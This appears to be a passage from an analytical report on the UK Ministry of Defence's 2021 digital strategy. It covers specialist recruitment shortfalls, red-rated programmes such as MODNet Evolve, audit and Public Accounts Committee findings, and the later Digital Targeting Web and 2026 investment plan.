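Pay was one obstacle to recruitment, since the Ministry couldn't match private companies. Parts of Defence also competed with each other for staff, and Defence Equipment and Support, the Ministry's equipment-buying organisation, had more freedom over pay than other parts. About 60% of Defence Digital's people worked in Corsham, a small town in Wiltshire where specialists were increasingly hard to find. Recruits to sensitive jobs also had to wait for security clearance. In June 2022, routine Developed Vetting, the most thorough check, took an average of 211 working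 days, or roughly ten months.

In April 2020, Defence Digital started a three-year programme to change its workforce through recruitment, training and cuts to non-digital jobs. More than two years later, it was still finishing the plan. In an internal review in 2021, it found the same problems that the National Audit Office had found in a 2015 survey of digital leaders across government. The auditors concluded that progress had been too slow and that the Ministry needed a different approach.

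Recruitment did speed up. In November 2022 Forte told MPs that 107 of about 150 specialists had joined, 65 more than in June if he was counting the same posts. He thought the Ministry would probably need to double the number over the next 18 months. Paul Lincoln, by then the second permanent secretary, wrote in his *Letter to Meg Hillier MP, Chair of the Public Accounts Committee* (2023) that the planned hires were complete by August 2023.

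The shortage also affected the savings plan. Contractors made up 570 of Defence Digital's 3,090 workers, and it could replace them with cheaper civil servants only if it recruited or trained the civil servants first.

### Milestones and ratings

Defence Digital ran more than 90 projects and programmes. It aimed to meet 90% of its most important delivery milestones, but met 76% in 2019-20, 57% in 2020-21 and 78% in 2021-22. The pandemic probably explains part of the fall in 2020-21. In June 2022 two-thirds of its projects had one of the top two ratings on its internal five-colour scale, about the same share as a year earlier.

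The largest programmes did worse. The Infrastructure and Projects Authority, a government body outside the Ministry of Defence that reviewed major projects, rated them green if success looked highly likely, amber if it looked feasible despite significant issues, and red if it appeared unachievable. As of March 2022, none of Defence Digital's five publicly rated programmes was green. The three that would supply the Backbone's core network, satellites and tactical communications for land forces were amber. New Style of IT Base and MODNet Evolve, which both concerned the everyday IT that staff use, were red. The government withheld the ratings of three more major Defence Digital programmes for defence or security reasons.

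It is hard to say whether this was an improvement. In 2018-19, four of five programmes were rated amber-red and one amber, but the authority has since dropped the amber-red rating, and the five programmes are not all the same ones.

New Style of IT Base was rated red even though it had upgraded the Ministry's core IT and supplied the laptops that let staff work from home during the pandemic. Alec Shelbrooke, a defence minister, told MPs in a written answer in September 2022 that the programme's systems were already in service (Parallel Parliament's *Defence*, 2022). Williams suggested that the programme might be red because the Ministry had never reset its official dates.

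### How MODNet Evolve ran short of people

MODNet Evolve had a more serious problem. Since 2005 the Ministry had bought its core IT from ATLAS, a consortium that included DXC Technology, Fujitsu, Airbus and CGI. In 2015 the Ministry judged the service unacceptable for users, who had an out-of-date operating system, little storage and few devices they could use away from their desks. It amended the contract to get upgrades, but then decided the contract was too large and gave the Ministry too little information and leverage. MODNet Evolve was to replace the ATLAS contract with separate contracts for devices, printing, records, office software and IT for Secret work.

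Lee approved the Ministry of Defence's *MoDNET EVOLVE Accounting Officer Assessment* in August 2021. An accounting officer assessment is a statement to Parliament on whether a major project is a proper use of public money. Lee judged the programme "deliverable in performance, cost and time". The assessment acknowledged that leaving a big IT contract takes a lot of resources and careful planning.

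Nine months later the Infrastructure and Projects Authority rated the programme red. Its reviewers found several vacancies, resignations, a heavy reliance on contractors, and staff who lacked the experience for their jobs. They urged the Ministry to strengthen the technical team quickly, and warned that the programme would otherwise fail to deliver the new Secret systems and users' devices and services.

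The shortage was so damaging partly because of how the programme was designed. Under a single contract, the supplier has to make the parts work together. When the Ministry split up the ATLAS contract, it took on that job itself, and so needed more of the technical staff it was already struggling to hire. Splitting the contract may still have been the right choice, given how little control the Ministry had under it, but the Ministry started before it had enough staff to do the work.

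The Ministry introduced a new service desk in October 2021 to support the change, and callers waited 55 minutes on average that month. The average time to resolve an incident rose from 290 working hours in November to 463 in January 2022. The average wait fell to two minutes by May, and the average resolution time fell to 210 working hours by July.

Williams told the Public Accounts Committee that 16 of MODNet Evolve's 19 parts were finished or on track, with the other three due over about 18 months. The programme overall was still rated red in Lincoln's 2023 letter. It reached amber at a review in April 2024, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Defence*.

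### A good strategy without a complete plan

The auditors found the strategy itself consistent with good practice, mainly because the Ministry treated data as an asset and recognised that people and processes matter as much as technology. All 16 CIOs supported it, had aligned their work with it or were trying to. The auditors also said the Ministry had made good progress in uniting its digital staff around common standards.

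The auditors' main criticism was the lack of an overall delivery plan. Without one, the Ministry could not show whether the strategy was on track, and had no sound basis for deciding which programme should get scarce specialists or money first. The auditors had to compile their own account of progress, which they said was not exhaustive. They called the 2025 target "ambitious", given the size of the task and how long the obstacles had lasted. That reads as serious doubt, because auditors tend to choose mild words, two of the five rated programmes were red, and most of the critical hires had still to be made.

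They made a single recommendation, which was that the Ministry should immediately write a clear delivery plan. It should:

- connect the strategy with the Ministry's other reforms and savings;
- put the necessary activities in order of priority;
- state the people, skills and funding they required;
- include indicators that would give early warning of trouble;
- use the same performance information across Defence.

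The Ministry agreed, and a spokesperson said on 28 October that "we are putting this plan in place immediately" (Hapgood, 2022, *MoD digital plan 'hampered by skills gaps and ageing tech'*). Less than three weeks later, Lee told MPs that the plan would be live from 1 April 2023. In the government's formal reply to the committee, published in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* in March 2023, the Ministry said the plan would cover all £4.4 billion of yearly digital spending. The Ministry had first referred to a "Strategy Delivery Plan" in the strategy, 22 months before the new start date.

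## How industry and Parliament responded, and where the work stood after 2025

Before the auditors reported in October 2022, few people outside the Ministry had assessed the strategy in public. techUK summarised each part of the document for its member companies, but did not discuss whether the plan would work or whether 2025 was realistic. Ruprai, writing for ADS, the trade body for aerospace, defence, security and space companies, also mostly summarised it. Ruprai welcomed the extra £1.6 billion and the investment in skills, and raised only the question of how the new AI centre would relate to the AI strategy that the Ministry had promised.

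The trade press did much the same. Computer Weekly's *MoD launches digital strategy* relied on the Ministry's own wording and quoted no outside expert. It also misreported Forte's promise of one refresh within 18 months as a plan to revise the strategy every 18 months. UKAuthority's *MoD plans to build Digital Backbone ecosystem* took a similar approach.

Both trade bodies represent companies that could expect to win work under the strategy, so their welcome is weak evidence that it was sound. Independent analysis from 2021 seems scarce. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, published a critical study in 2025, but it was about a newer project that depends on the Backbone.

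### The hearing in November 2022

The Public Accounts Committee questioned Williams, Lee, Forte and a senior general from Strategic Command almost nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Lee drew four lessons from the war. Ukraine had quickly mobilised the digital skills of its population. Russia had used the electromagnetic spectrum against Ukrainian forces, so British systems had to be secure by design. Western countries had donated equipment that could not all exchange data. Armed forces now needed code from private companies "tomorrow, not in 10 years' time", and the Ministry's procurement process made that difficult.

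Lee said the Ministry had begun to buy software differently through Commercial X, a scheme it had launched about three weeks earlier, and was training commercial officers to do so. Forte wanted more small companies as suppliers, but admitted that working with the Ministry was "cost-prohibitive" for them. He said the Ministry was tackling this.

Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, a member of the committee, doubted that the rest of the department shared Forte's priorities. He found no mention of digital in the *Defence and Security Industrial Strategy* of March 2021 until page 29, and no substantial discussion until page 99. This test is crude but fair for an industrial strategy, since the digital function needed the people who buy ships and vehicles to ask suppliers for usable data.

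Clifton-Brown also read Forte's foreword back to him and asked why the Ministry could not "have a plan and stick to a plan". Forte replied that the refresh would add to the strategy rather than restart it. About 80% of the effort was then going into foundations and 20% into using them, and he wanted to reverse those proportions by 2025. This is one of the few numerical targets set for the strategy as a whole, though it measures effort rather than results.

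Two programmes came up as examples of the difficulty. Clifton-Brown said the Army's new Ajax armoured vehicle would have limited technical capabilities until it got Morpheus, a communications project meant to end the Army's dependence on one manufacturer. Williams said Ajax could enter service without Morpheus, and Forte confirmed that the Army would keep using its existing communications system, Bowman.

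The other example was the core network. Forte said the Infrastructure and Projects Authority had recently rated that programme red because the Ministry had deliberately paused it to update the technical requirements before approaching suppliers. HM Treasury said it was amber again by February 2023. The authority's annual reports for 2022 and 2023 both rated it amber, so anyone who read only those reports would have missed the pause.

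### The committee's report and the government's answers

The Public Accounts Committee's *The Defence digital strategy* (2023), published on 3 February, was much harsher than the audit. Computer Weekly's *MoD needs to transform to succeed with digital strategy, says PAC* quoted the report's finding that the Ministry was "not well setup" to carry out digital change at the necessary pace and scale. In the committee's press release, *Time for MoD to fundamentally change the way it operates, says PAC* (2023), its chair, Meg Hillier, called the Ministry "frankly not up to the task it faces". Mark Francois, who led on the report, complained that the committee had been pointing out the same procurement weaknesses for decades.

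Hillier's main evidence was the two programmes that the Infrastructure and Projects Authority had rated unachievable. The criticism was fair for MODNet Evolve but less fair for New Style of IT Base, because people were already using its systems. The finding that the Ministry still had no delivery plan was harder to answer.

The committee made seven recommendations under six conclusions, and the government agreed to all of them in March 2023.

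| The committee's conclusion | What it asked for | What the government replied |
|---|---|---|
| The Ministry accepts that it has not transformed itself for modern warfare | An update in six months on its digital exploitation work and on changing its culture | A programme begun in July 2022, Digital Exploitation for Defence, would produce early working products in 2023 |
| It has no delivery plan to track progress | Results against the plan, and the measures used | An update by summer 2023, with specific measures |
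| It faces a considerable challenge in recruiting specialists | A new approach to recruitment, with its effect in numbers | A dedicated recruitment team and better pay; new advertising had raised graduate applications from 383 to 695 |
| It is struggling to deliver its largest digital programmes | An account of improvements, and the 2023 ratings | New standards, training and oversight |
| Budget pressure may make some future digital work unaffordable | A statement on whether the strategy has enough money | An answer after the government had updated the Integrated Review |
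| It cannot yet share and use data well enough across the forces and with partners | A way to measure the Backbone, and the balance between foundations and use | The Ministry would deliver the Backbone by 2025 and track it with performance indicators |

The committee asked how the Ministry would measure the Backbone, and the government replied that it would use indicators but did not name any. The recruitment figure counted applications rather than hires.

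### What the Ministry said it had delivered by 2023

Lincoln wrote to the committee on 31 August 2023 with a progress report. The figures are the Ministry's own:

- Defence Digital met 93% of its significant customer milestones in 2022-23, up from 78% a year earlier.
- User satisfaction rose from 86% to 93% in a year.
- The Foundry was running, and the AI centre had reached its full planned operating capability.
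- Fifteen applications used the shared digital identity service, against a target of 50 by 2025.
- Defensive cyber operations had reached a maturity level of 1.9, against a target of 3.
- The Ministry now had a single view of digital spending across Defence, which it put at £4.7 billion.

The identity figure is the most useful because it has a number, a target and a date. It is also rather discouraging, since even 50 would have been under 3% of the Ministry's applications and systems, and the plan to share data by default depended heavily on this service.

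The 93% is difficult to interpret because Lincoln gave it as an achievement "beyond" the government's major projects, so it may be weak evidence of how those were going. Of the six major digital programmes he discussed, five were rated amber and MODNet Evolve was still red, compared with four amber and two red the year before. New Style of IT Base had moved from red to amber as the Ministry prepared to close it. Lincoln said it had supplied 180,000 devices for Official work and 12,000 for Secret work. This was a large delivery, although of ordinary office IT.

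The Ministry was resetting the part of MODNet Evolve that dealt with future Secret systems and would keep the existing ones running for longer. It was also resetting Morpheus and had revised the programme's commercial plan. It had, however, signed a contract for Trinity, a network to connect deployed forces.

Lincoln introduced the letter as an update on every recommendation but answered only five of the seven, leaving out those on funding and on measuring the Backbone. Parliament's records list two later letters, Lincoln's *Correspondence from Paul Lincoln CB OBE VR, Second Permanent Secretary* (2023), dated 28 November, and one from the Ministry of Defence (2025), dated 26 February. The 2025 letter concerned the recommendation on measuring the Backbone, which the government had promised to carry out by April 2023. The Ministry was therefore still writing to the committee about the subject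 in the year the Backbone was due. The records give only the letters' subjects and dates, so they don't show whether the Ministry had settled on a measure.

### The promise that changed its name

The Ministry's chief technology officer wrote in Defence Digital's *Reflections on my first year in UK Defence* (February 2025) that the Backbone "powers everything". A year later Parliament's science and technology office, POST, described what the Backbone would do "once developed", and said it had had mixed success and was behind schedule. The Ministry used the name for both its existing networks and the joined-up version, so the two descriptions can both be right if the chief technology officer meant the existing networks and POST meant the joined-up version.

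The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for a £1 billion Digital Targeting Web to be operational by 2027, according to techUK's *Defence tech and the Strategic Defence Review*. The web would connect sensors, deciders and effectors, a job the Ministry had said in 2021 that the Backbone would be doing by 2025. The Backbone became a separate programme underneath the web, bringing together 11 sets of digital services.

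In POST's hypothetical example of the web in use, a Royal Navy ship detects drones approaching a British base on an island and shoots down some of them. The ship's data passes automatically to a nearby headquarters, where people confirm the threat and send an RAF jet after the remaining drones. Troops at the base follow events and prepare their own defences. This example depends on a fast connection between the services, which the seabed survey in the 2021 strategy did not need.

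Some parts of the Digital Targeting Web existed by 2026, mostly as single-service projects. The Army took a prototype of its system, Asgard, to a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. The Navy and RAF were working on the Maritime Fighting Web and NEXUS. Janes reported that the UK Commando Force had taken part in a test of the web's first version in Norway. These are encouraging signs, but connecting all of Defence would take much more than local trials.

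RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain’s Digital Targeting Web* (2025) found that the Ministry had repeated one of the main faults of the 2021 strategy. The targeting web was neither a project nor a programme, and had no defined end state. Officials told companies that they wanted to increase the scale, pace and precision of targeting by 2030, but set no overall measure of success. RUSI accepted that a flexible plan can adapt to new technology, but thought it could still include numerical targets.

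RUSI also thought the payment arrangements for suppliers would favour large firms. The teams building the web would have no dedicated funding until 2027, the year it was due, so companies would have to use existing contracts or work in the hope of being paid later. Small firms can rarely afford to wait that long. Forte had told MPs about a similar problem three years earlier.

### Where the organisations went

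RUSI blamed the Backbone's difficulties largely on Defence Digital's lack of organisational and financial authority. The Ministry tried to correct this through Defence Reform, a wider reorganisation. It moved Defence Digital from Strategic Command (which became the Cyber and Specialist Operations Command) to the new National Armaments Director Group, which also includes the Ministry's equipment buyers and its research agency. If the move works, the people who set data standards and the people who buy ships will answer to the same director, which might weaken the old boundary between IT and platforms.

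But the reorganisation created a new division of responsibility for the targeting web. The Cyber and Specialist Operations Command became responsible for what it achieves, and the armaments group for building it. RUSI said the command's role was to orchestrate, with limited power to compel anyone, and warned that the two bodies could pursue competing plans.

The Ministry also upgraded Forte's job. The recruitment firm Korn Ferry's *Director General Defence Chief Digital & Information Officer* (2026), an advertisement from February, offered £270,000 to £300,000 for someone to lead the development of "a single Digital Strategy for Defence". In August, the Ministry announced that Dan Rodenhurst would take over in September, with a seat on the Defence Executive Committee. The Ministry put his workforce at more than 3,000 specialists, about as many as Defence Digital had in 2021, which suggests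 that most digital staff in other parts of Defence still don't report to him.

The Ministry of Defence kept the AI centre, and in June 2026 its *Defence Investment Plan* called it the "enduring centre for AI delivery". The plan also gave £100 million over four years to Taskforce RAID, a new team with special freedoms that reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff and works in bursts of six to nine months. The creation of a second team suggests that the ministry may not have been satisfied with how quickly the AI centre delivered.

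The Foundry is harder to trace. Lincoln reported in 2023 that it was running, but the investment plan's chapters on the Backbone and on AI do not mention it. In those chapters, Project FRONTIER, which also received £100 million, is responsible for providing decision-support applications across Defence. The Ministry had wanted something similar from the Foundry, so FRONTIER may have taken over some of its work.

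### Dates and money

The Secret cloud, originally due by the end of 2022, had slipped furthest. Some service existed by 2023, when Lincoln reported more capacity on a Secret cloud housed on the Ministry's own premises. But the investment plan promised a first working version of the Defence-wide Secret cloud for "later in 2026", about four years late if this is the service promised in the Ministry's AI strategy. Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025) said that without trusted networks, usable data and a Secret cloud, plans for AI and drones would "remain just talk".

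The core network was also late. RUSI reported criticism that the programme was poorly defined, fragmented and not focused enough on combat, which makes Forte's deliberate pause in 2022 look less successful than he had hoped. RUSI also found that in 2025 the Ministry still did not properly understand what its digital estate contained, a problem it had admitted in 2021.

RUSI understood the government to have promised a first version of the targeting web by the end of 2026 and full capability by the end of 2027. The investment plan, which techUK (2026) and others had expected in autumn 2025, was published on 30 June 2026 and put full operating capability between 2030 and 2035. The Ministry could still meet the 2027 date with a more limited version, but full capability would come at least two years later than RUSI had understood and at least four years after the Backbone was supposed to be connecting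 sensors to weapons.

By then techUK had become much more critical than in 2021. In *DefTech and the DIP*, it said the Backbone had suffered setbacks and delays for five years, partly because nobody was clear about its purpose or who had authority over its design. techUK represents suppliers, who have an interest in blaming their customer, but RUSI had reached a similar view about authority.

The investment plan set aside £5.5 billion for the Backbone and £1.8 billion for the targeting web over the four years to 2029-30, and at least £17 billion for the two together from 2030 to 2035. techUK gave the Backbone's total as £1.8 billion, probably by mistaking the web's figure for the Backbone's. The Ministry said in a written answer in July (UK Parliament, *Military Intelligence*, 2026) that the £5.5 billion covered cloud platforms, networks, data centres, applications and cyber defence. That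 would include much of what Defence Digital already ran, so the figure is not comparable with the extra £1.6 billion of 2021.

In the same answer, the Ministry described £420 million of that budget differently. Under the investment plan, the money was to improve connectivity and replace "fragmented services and networks". Two weeks later, the Ministry said the money would fund four urgent measures to protect the Backbone, in cyber security, cryptography and gateways. It declined to give details for security reasons.

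### What remained unreported

The Ministry does not appear to have published a final account of the three outcomes it promised for 2025, and no second audit of the strategy seems to have followed the one in 2022. No public figures show how many applications used the identity service at the end of 2025, or whether Forte had reversed his 80/20 split. The 2025 review, published by the Ministry, found a "persistent shortage" of people with digital, AI and data skills. Lincoln had told MPs two years earlier that the planned specialist hires were complete, so the plan had evidently called for fewer specialists than the Ministry needed.

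Programme ratings may also become less informative. The National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA), which replaced the Infrastructure and Projects Authority, had 44 Ministry of Defence projects in its portfolio in March 2026, five of them classed as IT. In April it cut the whole portfolio from 189 projects to about 80 and left departments to manage the rest (NISTA, 2026). Any digital programme it dropped could lose its public rating.

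In October 2025 an MP asked how far the Ministry had aligned the architecture and standards of its networks above Secret with those of the wider digital network. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, replied that the Ministry does not comment on the detail of networks at Secret or above (Parallel Parliament, *Military Intelligence*, 2025). Those networks would carry much of the targeting data, so outsiders can't check the most important part of the Backbone.
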